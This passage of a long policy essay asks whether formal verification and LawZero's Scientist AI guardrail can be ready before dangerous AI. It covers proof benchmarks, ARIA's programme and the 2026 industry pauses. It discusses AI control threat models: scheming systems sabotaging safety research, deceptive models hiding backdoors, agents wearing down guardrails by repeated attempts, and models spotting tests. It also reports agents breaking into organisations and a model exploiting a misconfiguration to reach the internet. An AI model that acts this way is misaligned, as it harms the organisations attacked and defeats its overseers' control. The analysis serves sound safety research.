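Progress in mathematics has been even faster. When Ammann wrote her reply, the best score on miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal language, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent within a year. By August 2025, as Bursuc and colleagues note, a system called Seed-Prover had reached 99.6 per cent. In research mathematics, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Gauss, an AI agent from Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres. In eight dimensions it worked from a detailed plan people had prepared, and in 24 dimensions from the original paper.

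On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it produced about one family of results for every eleven problems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean.

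The other 58 per cent depend on human readers for now. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen more. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error, but the manuscript beside a correct Lean proof can still contain one. *ProofStudio* (2026) cites an October preprint in whose title Hansen makes this point about OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders cannot yet repeat the work. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until OpenAI releases the model. This matters less for verification than it might seem, because the validity of a Lean proof does not depend on how many agents or attempts it took.

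These results are strong evidence that finding proofs will not remain the bottleneck. They are much weaker evidence about world models, because mathematicians start from definitions that their field has already made precise. Even in mathematics, formalising a question takes care. Epoch AI, a research organisation, recently built a test from 68 open problems. It took formal statements of 50 of them from a Google project and had an AI formalise the other 18. Epoch AI warns that those 18 statements may contain errors, though they are fairly simple, and that a Lean check is useful only if the formal statement is correct.

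### Models and specifications

Far fewer studies have measured how well AI writes specifications, and the results are poorer. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave models plain-language descriptions of systems and asked for specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how the parts of a computer system may behave. A program then explored every state that each specification allowed and tested whether the required properties held. The strongest model was correct 16 per cent of the time, or 26 per cent when the researchers told it which names to use. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than they wrote a correct specification.

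| Task for the AI | What people supplied | Best result by one model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prove existing Dafny programs correct (Bursuc and colleagues) | Program and specification | 89% |
| Write and prove short Lean programs (Bursuc and colleagues) | Specification | 18% |
| Write and prove whole Lean projects (Ye and colleagues) | Specifications | 27 of 43 (63%) |
| Write a TLA+ specification (Bisharat and colleagues) | Plain-language description | 16% (26% with names) |

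The rows are not directly comparable. The two Lean tests are about a year apart, and the later one gave its agents far more time. The weakness in TLA+ may also be partly due to a shortage of training examples, which *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), a study of 30 language models, gives as one cause of the difficulty. Better training could fix that. But *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that formal models of large systems are notoriously expensive to write and maintain, and that most earlier work with AI dealt only with small pieces of code.

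The xv6 project is more informative because one team did both kinds of work with the same agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper, much of it to set out the plan and the specifications. Changing specifications took longer than any other part of the development. Several times an agent worked for days on a badly posed problem, adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Each time the researchers concluded that they had not understood the problem well enough, threw the work away and wrote a more precise goal. In three cases they needed three rounds to find a goal that worked.

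The researchers learned of their worst specification error only near the end, when they asked whether all the projects were finished. The theorem about crash safety assumed that the machine started with a fresh copy of its disk after every reboot, so it did not cover files that a crash might have damaged. The proof was still valid, so the proof checker reported no error. An agent had recorded the problem as one bullet point in a long project document, which the researchers had not read in full. Ammann's plan could fail in the same way, because it depends on experts reading what the AI writes.

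Fast proving helps somewhat with specification. The researchers sometimes gave an agent a rough specification and told it to attempt the proof, expecting it to fail, because the places where it got stuck showed them what to change. A failed proof also led them to an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which was their world model. One processor core could cancel a program's access to a piece of memory, and another could accidentally restore it. But this method finds only errors that obstruct a proof. It misses a specification that requires too little, because that makes the proof easier.

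Such errors are common. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful programs by hand, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor AI translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the cases, the AI had proved something other than what people wanted. Ye and colleagues also had agents look for faults in their specifications by trying to prove that no program could satisfy them. They point out that this cannot show whether a specification describes the intended behaviour.

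All these examples concern software, which is already precise before anyone models it. The xv6 team could start from a processor model that the industry already maintained. There is no comparable measurement of how much AI speeds up the modelling of power grids or human cells, and Dickson's doubts about them remain largely untested. But his claim that useful help must wait for superintelligence looks too strong, since commercially available agents have already helped two people specify an operating system.

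The work that doesn't speed up limits how far faster proving can bring M forward. If a project would take twelve years, eight for proofs and four for modelling and specification, making the proofs 20 times faster would reduce the total to 4.4 years. Another twentyfold improvement would save less than five months, because modelling and specification would still take four years.

### Greenblatt's sum

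Greenblatt tried to estimate how much extra research AI could contribute before it becomes dangerous. As in his argument about safety cases, he assumed that AI would surpass top human experts within four years. He also assumed, quite optimistically, that before then AI would let safety researchers work at 3 times their normal rate for one year and 10 times for another. He actually expects AI capable of the tenfold speedup to arrive less than a year before AI that surpasses top experts.

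A year at 3 times the normal rate yields two extra research-years, and a year at 10 times yields nine. Greenblatt assumes that half the benefit disappears because companies take time to adopt new tools, precautions slow the AI down, and safety work may be unusually hard to speed up. That leaves 1 and 4.5 extra years, or 5.5 in total. These round to his figures of six extra research-years, five of them from the tenfold systems. Four calendar years would then contain about nine and a half years of research.

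But the company would also need a safety case for the tenfold systems, showing at least that they would not sabotage the safety research. Greenblatt doubts that they would be even four times less likely to scheme than the expert-beating AI. He thinks this safety case might be harder to make on a short timeline than the one for the expert-beating AI, because hardly any AI help would be available before the tenfold systems arrived. If the company could not trust them, it would get only about five years' worth of research done in the four years. Greenblatt expects far greater acceleration once the expert-beating AI exists, but by then the company would already be running the system it needed the research for.

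His sum leaves out the advantage that verification gets from proof checkers. A tenfold AI that wanted to sabotage the research could withhold a proof, but it could not get a false one past a sound checker. People could therefore use its proofs without a safety case about its honesty, provided they kept it secure enough that it could not escape or interfere with the checker. They could not use its world models on the same terms, because a saboteur might leave out one way for the gas plant to fail and then write valid proofs about everything else.

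Suppose a verification-first programme needs nine more research-years and has Greenblatt's four calendar years to do them in. With full use of the tenfold systems, it would just finish. If it could use only their proofs, and proofs made up half of their contribution, it would complete 7.25 research-years and fall almost two short. The missing work would be modelling and specification, which people would have to do themselves or check line by line.

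## The reply that part of the work can be used early

A research programme that needs twelve years to finish may produce something useful after one, so M can have a different date for each part of the work. This reply succeeds only if some part comes into use before dangerous capability arrives and also makes a catastrophe less likely. For example, a verified timetable for delivery vans could be ready next year and save diesel, but it would not make advanced AI safer.

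Two organisations now rely on this reply. ARIA started its Safeguarded AI programme to put verified gatekeepers around powerful AI, and has since redirected it to verified software. LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, wants to offer a rough version of its Scientist AI as a filter on other developers' models and add the mathematical guarantees later.

### ARIA's plan in 2024

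Dalrymple anticipated the too-late objection from the start. He wrote that very little research went into quantitative safety guarantees because most people thought they were impossible, or would take too long and offer too little compared with using frontier models directly. He split the programme into three parts, each intended to refute a widespread claim.

The tools team would respond to the objection that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. It would build a language in which engineers who are not mathematicians could describe a power grid or an epidemic, and software to check proofs about those descriptions. A machine-learning team would then respond to the claim that AI trained to meet such specifications could not compete. ARIA planned to fund one British institution with very strong security to do this work. Its staff would fine-tune frontier models to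 help experts write world models, to reason consistently about them, to prove that actions were safe, and to train controllers that a verifier could check. Finally, businesses and researchers would put verified controllers to work to show that people would use them.

Dalrymple hoped the demonstration would persuade governments and companies to agree to keep powerful AI inside verified systems. Their willingness to agree depended on how long they expected to wait and how much of AI's economic value they expected to have in the meantime. In a simple game-theory model, he estimated that they currently expected a wait of 30 years with 3 per cent of the value. With a wait that long, they would not want an agreement. With a wait of roughly 14 to 25 years, they would all gain from an agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it. Below about 14 years, keeping the agreement becomes a rational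 choice. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would reduce the expected wait to 13 years and raise the expected share to 6 per cent.

The early product in this plan was therefore evidence. A verified controller for one power grid would not restrain an advanced AI, but it might persuade that AI's developers to wait for a system that could. In the inequality, it was supposed to increase D, the delay from a pause. That could work only if the demonstration was ready before the leading developers had committed themselves.

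### Two cancellations

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped choosing its machine-learning team. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants, because general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the team was supposed to develop. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked why they should not stop at once. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the work to the tools.

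ARIA later cancelled the next round of funding for power grids, supply chains and other physical systems, but let teams already at work finish. One of them had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and had built mathematical models of what they do. According to ARIA's programme page, the funding was cancelled because the original plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had falsified it. The gatekeeper was meant to be a much safer way to use such AI than a general chat service, but that case is harder to make when companies already sell the chat service.

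In 2026 Ammann took over as director from Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. Her new version of *Safeguarded AI*, published in May, shifted the programme's aim towards resilience, which means making society harder to damage. She explained that AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected and that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. In January, Dalrymple had also told the *Guardian* that the world "may not have time" to prepare for the risks of cutting-edge AI (Milmo 2026, *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*).

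### What is due by the end of 2027

The programme has £59 million and ends in late 2027. Its theorists must produce a set of languages for world models, specifications and proofs, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Other teams are building software on top of it. Today's proof tools are designed for people, who mostly work on text files. Ammann wants a database that many AI agents can work on at once and that could store a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. She also wants better ways for people to audit specifications, because agents will write far more than anyone can read. ARIA will release the tools as open source by default.

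The applications are now in cybersecurity, where ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose operators now use the internet for much of the traffic that dedicated wires once carried.

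Under ARIA's call for proposals, each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then a separate red team, which has had full access to the work, spends a week trying to break it. In the last week the builders study the results and choose a harder target. The call set the earliest start at 1 September 2026 and the finish at the end of November 2027, which leaves room for eight cycles. A team that started on the first day would have its first component under attack by the middle of October, so M is only weeks for small pieces of software.

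There is some evidence that such components work. A decade ago HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, put verified software, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles. The software held up under sustained attack by red teams, even on a helicopter that carries a crew. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. Such components are also clearly needed. The call reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

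ARIA's call covers attacks that exploit faulty code, but not those that rely on deceived employees, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers. By ARIA's figures, attacks that need no deception or compromised supplier account for 30 to 40 per cent of the global cost of cyberattacks. Most of the cost would therefore remain even if engineers verified every program in use. Specifications can also fail to cover some attacks, which is why ARIA is paying for a red team.

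### How much ARIA has conceded

ARIA has conceded a good deal. Anyone who said in 2024 that the gatekeeper would arrive too late to affect how companies first released powerful AI was right. ARIA says it believes in the vision as strongly as before, and Ammann still lists power grids and medical devices among later uses. But she no longer plans around an agreement that would make developers wait, so she has stopped counting on a large D in the inequality. T has also come closer.

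The same progress has also brought part of M closer. ARIA could give up its machine-learning team because general-purpose models were learning to do the team's work, and others were paying to develop them. This fits the evidence on automated proof, where the newest coding agents do better than specialised systems.

The new aim also gives early results a different purpose, which is to delay T by making the world less fragile. T depends on how fragile the world is as well as on how capable the AI is. Suppose AI will be able to black out a country through its current grid software by 2028, but will not be able to get past a verified firewall until 2030. For this one danger, the firewall delays T by two years, even though nobody has verified anything about the AI. Dalrymple's 2024 plan also mentioned resilience, but as something that AI inside verified systems would eventually provide. Ammann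 has put resilience first and made it independent of the gatekeeper.

But the earliest danger determines T. If AI makes an engineered virus possible in 2028, T stays at 2028 no matter how good the firewall around the grid is. That firewall also does little about an AI that sabotages research inside the company that built it, though the project on containing agents comes closer to that problem. If somebody installs the components in time, the eight projects can therefore help with part of the danger, which is enough to defeat the strong conclusion that the work is worthless.

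This reply does not refute the weak conclusion, that the money would do more good elsewhere. The obvious alternative is to use AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. ARIA answers that repairs fix flaws one at a time, while a proof removes a whole class of them. That is true of any program that has a proof, but defenders can start scanning millions of lines of unverified code right away. The red team's reports should help to settle which approach is the better use of the money. They would be most informative if the team also spent a week attacking an ordinary, well-maintained program that does the same job as the verified one.

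Some of the benefit also depends on AI behaving well. Ammann assumes that people can use AI agents without trusting them blindly, but she leaves open how much the agents will help and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Early use could also bring T forward. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test. Models trained that way would verify software better, but they would probably also be a little more capable in general. The effect on T is likely to be small, since these companies already train on a lot of mathematics and code.

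### How LawZero would train a predictor

Unlike ARIA, which has kept its proofs but applied them to simpler things, LawZero still works on advanced AI and is prepared to start without proofs. Although Bengio helped to introduce guaranteed safe AI, he told Rob Wiblin of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that a mathematical formula for harm is "essentially impossible" wherever people and society are involved. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability of harms described in ordinary language.

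Bengio blames the dangers of current models on how companies train them. Companies first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for giving answers people like or for completing tasks. He thinks imitation passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards can teach a model to pursue goals nobody gave it. Scientist AI would use the same raw text and kinds of neural network, but a different training objective.

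LawZero would begin by labelling the text. Nearly every sentence would be recorded as something somebody said, with the speaker, date and place if known. A much smaller set of statements, including proved theorems, the outputs of computer programs and some scientific measurements, would be labelled as true.

The network then learns to assign probabilities to statements and to suggest explanations for what it reads. If it reads a post that claims the Earth is flat, the training makes it estimate the probability that the Earth really is flat, and also look for other reasons why somebody might write such a post. The ideal answer comes from Bayes' rule:

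**P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)**

An explanation gains weight if it predicts the data well, and simpler explanations start with more weight. Suppose there are only two explanations, with equal starting weights. The first, that the Earth is flat, gives the posts a probability of 0.9 but the satellite measurements a probability of only 0.0001. The second, that the Earth is round and the writers belong to a group with a false belief, gives the posts a probability of 0.3 and the measurements 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.00009 for the first and 0.27 for the second, so the predictor should put the chance of a flat Earth at about 1 in 3,000. More posts from the same group should make little difference, because the false belief explains those too.

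Once the system is trained, users can ask a question in the form reserved for facts and get the probability that a statement is true. An ordinary chatbot has instead learned what a person might say about it. Bengio would also train the system to report its confidence in its own estimate.

The training has one more requirement, which Bengio calls consequence invariance. The predictor is rewarded only for explaining data that already exist, never for what happens after somebody reads its answer. He compares the predictor to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people act foolishly on it. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions would have a reason to lie, because it could mislead people into giving it more computers or making the world easier to predict.

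Bengio admits that the network may hold beliefs it never expresses in language, which questions in English would not reveal. He also says that most topics of interest, such as what people want, have no verified answers to learn from, so the predictor has to infer the truth from what people say, using the idea of truth it learned from theorems and measurements. Whether an action would harm somebody is very often a question of this kind, so the guardrail would depend on the part of the training with the fewest facts to check against.

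### How the guardrail would block an action

The first planned use is as a guardrail around AI agents that other companies have built. Suppose a company asks its agent to free some disk space, and the agent tries to delete a folder that contains the only backups. The surrounding software holds the command while the predictor estimates how likely the command is to cause a serious loss of data. The software then compares this estimate with a threshold, which Bengio thinks society should choose according to the kind of harm.

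If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the predictor estimates the probability of harm at 1 in 50, the software blocks the command. It can also block the command if the estimate is 1 in 2,000 but the predictor's output shows that the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100. If the description of harm is vague, such as "serious loss", the predictor divides probability among the possible meanings. This moves the estimate away from zero, and the software will probably block the command. This caution creates work for people. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day and the predictor is uncertain about 2 per cent of them, somebody would have to review 20 steps a day.

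The guardrail takes the place of ARIA's gatekeeper, but it relies on a learned estimate, which can be wrong in ways that an attacker can look for. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 100 harmful actions. If an agent can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. If the company shuts the agent down after the first refusal, the chance is 1 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how the company responds to a refusal. An agent that learned from its refusals would succeed more often than in this example, and Bengio says that any imperfect guardrail will fail against a fully adversarial agent.

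He has a remedy for LawZero's own future agent. The agent and its guardrail would be the same network answering different questions, and training would keep the agent away from actions the guardrail is uncertain about. But LawZero can't do this with an agent that another company has already trained by reinforcement learning, so his remedy doesn't cover the use that could come first, which is guarding such agents.

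It is also unclear how capable the guardrail has to be. Bengio says that an agent could defeat a monitor less intelligent than itself, but also that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Both can be true, because it takes less skill to see that a command deletes the backups than to write the program that issued it. The danger that seems to worry him most is harder to spot. Companies increasingly use AI to help design the next AI, and a deceptive model could hide a backdoor in the code. A guardrail would have to understand that code nearly as well as the model that wrote it. A small early version could therefore catch crude dangers well before it could catch subtle ones.

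Even a weaker monitor may help if it is independent. Wiblin interpreted Anthropic's documents to mean that the company uses its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, because other models were not clever enough. If the agent had a hidden goal, the monitor might then have it too. A predictor with different training would be less likely to share that goal, so using it alongside the Mythos monitor might catch more than using either alone.

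### The guarantee and its conditions

Bengio argues on theoretical grounds that the predictor has an exponentially small probability of achieving any goal that is both challenging and harmful. A goal is "challenging" if a neural network with random parameters could achieve it only by astonishing luck. Training starts from such a network and moves it towards the ideal Bayesian predictor. To carry out a harmful scheme, the network would have to depart far from that ideal, and training penalises such departures. The argument also requires noise in training.

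*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026) makes separate cases for the predictor's accuracy and its safety. The case for accuracy needs assumptions about engineering and about what statements mean. The case for safety relies on consequence invariance and a guardrail, and leads to a mathematical bound. The paper then argues that one of the quantities involved should be small for realistic threats, and an appendix offers further "plausibility arguments". These arguments are informal, so a reader who accepts the proof still has to judge them.

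The conditions matter for timing because they determine which version of Scientist AI gets the guarantee. Bengio says the guarantee requires training from scratch. LawZero could instead continue training a company's best model with the new objective, which would be quicker and much cheaper, but he accepts that this would lose the guarantee. LawZero would then need experiments to show that the model had become more honest. Even the full guarantee would cover only harm that the AI does of its own accord. It would not stop a person from removing the guardrail or using the AI to seize power, which Bengio now considers more likely than an accidental loss of control.

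### Bengio's answer to the charge of lateness

Wiblin put it to Bengio that a company might say the idea is nice in theory but a distraction, because there is no time for it. At different points, Bengio replied that the work is close to current methods, that a rough version will help before the full one is ready, and that the stakes justify trying whatever the odds of success.

Bengio argues that because the training resembles what companies already do, LawZero can reuse existing networks, training techniques and data, and any improvements that companies make to them. He does not think the work will take a decade. When Wiblin asked whether LawZero could train a "scrappy" version within a few months or a year, Bengio said that was exactly the plan. This makes an early M believable for the predictor. The similarity is weaker evidence that the training will produce honesty, which LawZero has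 to show.

He calls the rough version part of an "anytime answer", a plan that yields something useful whenever time runs out and stronger guarantees if there is more time. He concedes that the mathematics probably would not apply to the first version, because that version would not meet all the conditions, but he expects it to be much better than what companies have now. Companies could add it to their existing monitors to reduce the risk while LawZero works on an agent.

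This is a good reply to anyone who calls LawZero's work useless, but it changes what LawZero is offering. The early guardrail would be an unverified monitor with unusual training, and companies should judge it by experiment, like any other monitor. Its success would not show that guaranteed systems will be ready in time. Lower risk also doesn't create more time by itself, because a company whose agents cause fewer accidents may give them wider access, and its rivals will carry on as before. The guardrail would increase D only if someone chose to use the extra safety to wait.

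The argument from the stakes is the weakest. Bengio says that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. But this would justify any programme with some chance of success, and funders can't support all of them. Wiblin's comparison is more useful. If improving present methods cuts the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, it removes 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect method that removed the rest would remove only 10. Bengio answered that going to zero is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, which is true but doesn't help anyone comparing expected deaths.

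He then made a better point, that doing one kind of work does not rule out the other, and that his costs a fraction of what companies spend. If an early guardrail cut the remaining 10 per cent risk by a tenth, it would lower the risk by one percentage point, a fortieth of the reduction Wiblin credited to all the improvements in present methods. The guardrail would be good value if it cost less than a fortieth as much as those improvements, but neither man estimated what the improvements cost.

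### Money, and who would train the full version

By April 2026 LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy, and Bengio was negotiating with several governments and expected to have hundreds of millions soon. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned US$725 billion in capital spending for the year, about 20,000 times what LawZero had raised (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Even US$500 million would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that spending. The comparison exaggerates LawZero's handicap, since the companies' money also buys data centres that serve customers for years, but it shows why Bengio does not expect his organisation to build the full system. A Scientist AI that could act as an agent would need about as much computing power as a state-of-the-art model, and he says that companies, governments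 or much larger donors would have to pay for it.

To persuade them, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and measure whether they deceive less than ordinary models of the same size without being less capable. Kimi K2 is about a hundred times larger. A good result would show that the objective works in small networks, but some of the behaviour Bengio worries about appears in the most advanced models, which can detect when they are being tested. A small model may be honest partly because it isn't capable enough to deceive anyone. Further training of a frontier model would test this better, but it wouldn't provide the guarantee.

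The adoption lag, L, also differs between the two versions. Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio agreed, but pointed out that companies using a full-sized language model as a monitor already pay that much. They could replace the monitor with a predictor at little extra cost if tests showed that the predictor was more honest. In April, Bengio was still hoping that a proof of concept would persuade companies to adopt it.

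The guaranteed version would require a company to commit an entire frontier training run to an objective that nobody has tried at that scale. Bengio hopes commercial interest will help. He suspects Scientist AI could be more capable than present models, because it would have to support its conclusions with explicit chains of reasoning. Wiblin wondered whether it might have broad knowledge but still perform poorly on practical tasks, as earlier chatbots did when using web pages. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Only experiments can settle this, and a company will want to see the results before it risks a flagship model.

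Bengio said strengthening the demonstration would need a year or two of engineering. If that produced convincing results by April 2028, and a company then took 18 months to scale up the method, the guaranteed version would be ready in October 2029. In Greenblatt's four-year scenario, AI surpasses top human experts by January 2029. The guaranteed version would arrive nine months later, but an unguaranteed guardrail could have been in use since 2027.

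## The reply that racing developers can be slowed

On those dates, LawZero would need the companies ahead of it to wait only nine months, while other verification-first programmes need years. Whether a pause can provide enough time in either case depends on D, the delay it adds before dangerous capability arrives. How large D can be depends mainly on who takes part in the pause.

### How much time a slowdown can add

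The fastest developer still working sets T, so a company that stops alone can delay dangerous capability only until the next company reaches it. Suppose the leader would reach it in January 2029 and its closest rival in April. If the leader stops for two years, D is three months. It could be less, because the rival may pick up the leader's customers and staff.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the gap between one American developer and the next is usually a few months at most, and that Chinese models usually trail American ones by no more than six to twelve months. A pause by one company can therefore gain a few months, and a pause by every American company perhaps six to twelve, which might just be enough for LawZero.

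These limits are rough because a follower's speed depends partly on the leader. A company that copies published methods, or trains its models on a rival's output, will slow down when there is nothing new to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that America's lead over China is larger than Amodei thinks, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier much further.

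If every developer stops, nobody's lead matters, and D is about as long as the halt. The halt works only while every country with enough chips takes part and can tell that the others are complying.

If developers agree to work more slowly, whatever time remains before dangerous capability will last longer. If it is two years away and everyone halves their speed, it will take four years, so D is two years. If everyone works at 90 per cent of their present speed, D is less than three months. The developers need some way to measure speed, and they have to slow the whole process. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled a six-week delay to the first stage of training while other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the median effect is to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

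### From an open-ended halt to an extra year

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants the longest delay. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. Inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance, and members would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk, so D would be as long as the proofs took. The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

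Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, before any agreement, partly to show China that America is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down by other means. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

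Bengio has also started asking for time. Canada and Germany recently committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that it now lacks time and people. He rejects the argument that America must get to self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, so it makes little sense to hurry so that one of them gets there first.

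Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for less. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He would not halt training, but he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
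- AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*Pacing the Frontier* was already the title of a public letter in July 2026, and people had called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI by studying them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This argument applies less to formal verification, whose researchers could have used three more years to build modelling languages and proof tools regardless of which models were available.

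According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would spend the time on alignment, interpretability, testing and more careful operations. Verification researchers would benefit even if he did not choose verification, since ARIA and LawZero would get the extra time too. But he is asking for more time than America's lead over China allows. To get two years, he needs either China's agreement or a wider lead, which is one reason he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

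### Why a company would not stop alone

Greenblatt thinks a company that waited until it could make a high-assurance safety case would wait many years and no longer be competitive at the frontier. He makes an exception for a pause that governments or a strong agreement impose on every major developer.

He also thinks a careful company often should not stop, even if it cares only about safety. If it stays ahead, it can use its AI to reduce the danger from other companies' systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that the careful company's work carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's carries 10 per cent. If the careful company's AI can cut the rival's risk to 7 per cent, the total risk is about 9 per cent if the company continues, compared with 10 if it stops. If its AI can cut the rival's risk only to 9 per cent, the total from continuing is about 11, and the company should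 stop.

But every company can use this argument. Greenblatt expects the heads of less responsible companies to reason the same way, and people who run a company tend to overrate how responsible it is. He thinks companies would probably carry on even if they believed their work imposed a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year. If they believed the risk was above 50 per cent, he expects at least some would stop and concentrate on warning others.

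Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause follows much the same logic. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company without a lead adds almost nothing to D by stopping, so the new rule is reasonable if Anthropic's choice doesn't affect what its rivals do. But Lifland's plan depends on rivals responding to a pause, and they have less reason to respond to a company that has promised not to stop in a close race.

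Greenblatt's account of the industry is out of date in one respect. In January 2025 he could say that few companies had publicly accepted that slowing down might ever be right, and that almost none showed interest in coordinating. Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support after Amodei's September essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, though not that it should stop. In Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he says that companies should first do what they can alone and that they will need governments most for international coordination.

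President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and several companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves, but neither commits anyone to slow down.

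Amodei himself opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is useful because such a pause would remove his concern about authoritarian states and leave only the other two reasons. If Amodei would still oppose it, he and MIRI disagree about how hard safety is, and an agreement with China would not settle that disagreement.

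### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped or delayed parts of their work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, while its largest planned run remained on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic described its own summer restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

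The next pause in training came after an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted 11 days. OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes to OpenAI researchers' safety concerns.

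Anthropic's autumn measures did not follow any particular incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes a delay to pretraining (the first stage of training) and a waiting period before new models may help develop their successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports a pause in general releases.

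| Developer and time | Trigger | Scope | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Growing risk in developing and testing its models | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; largest planned training run | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; until 28 August for the large run |
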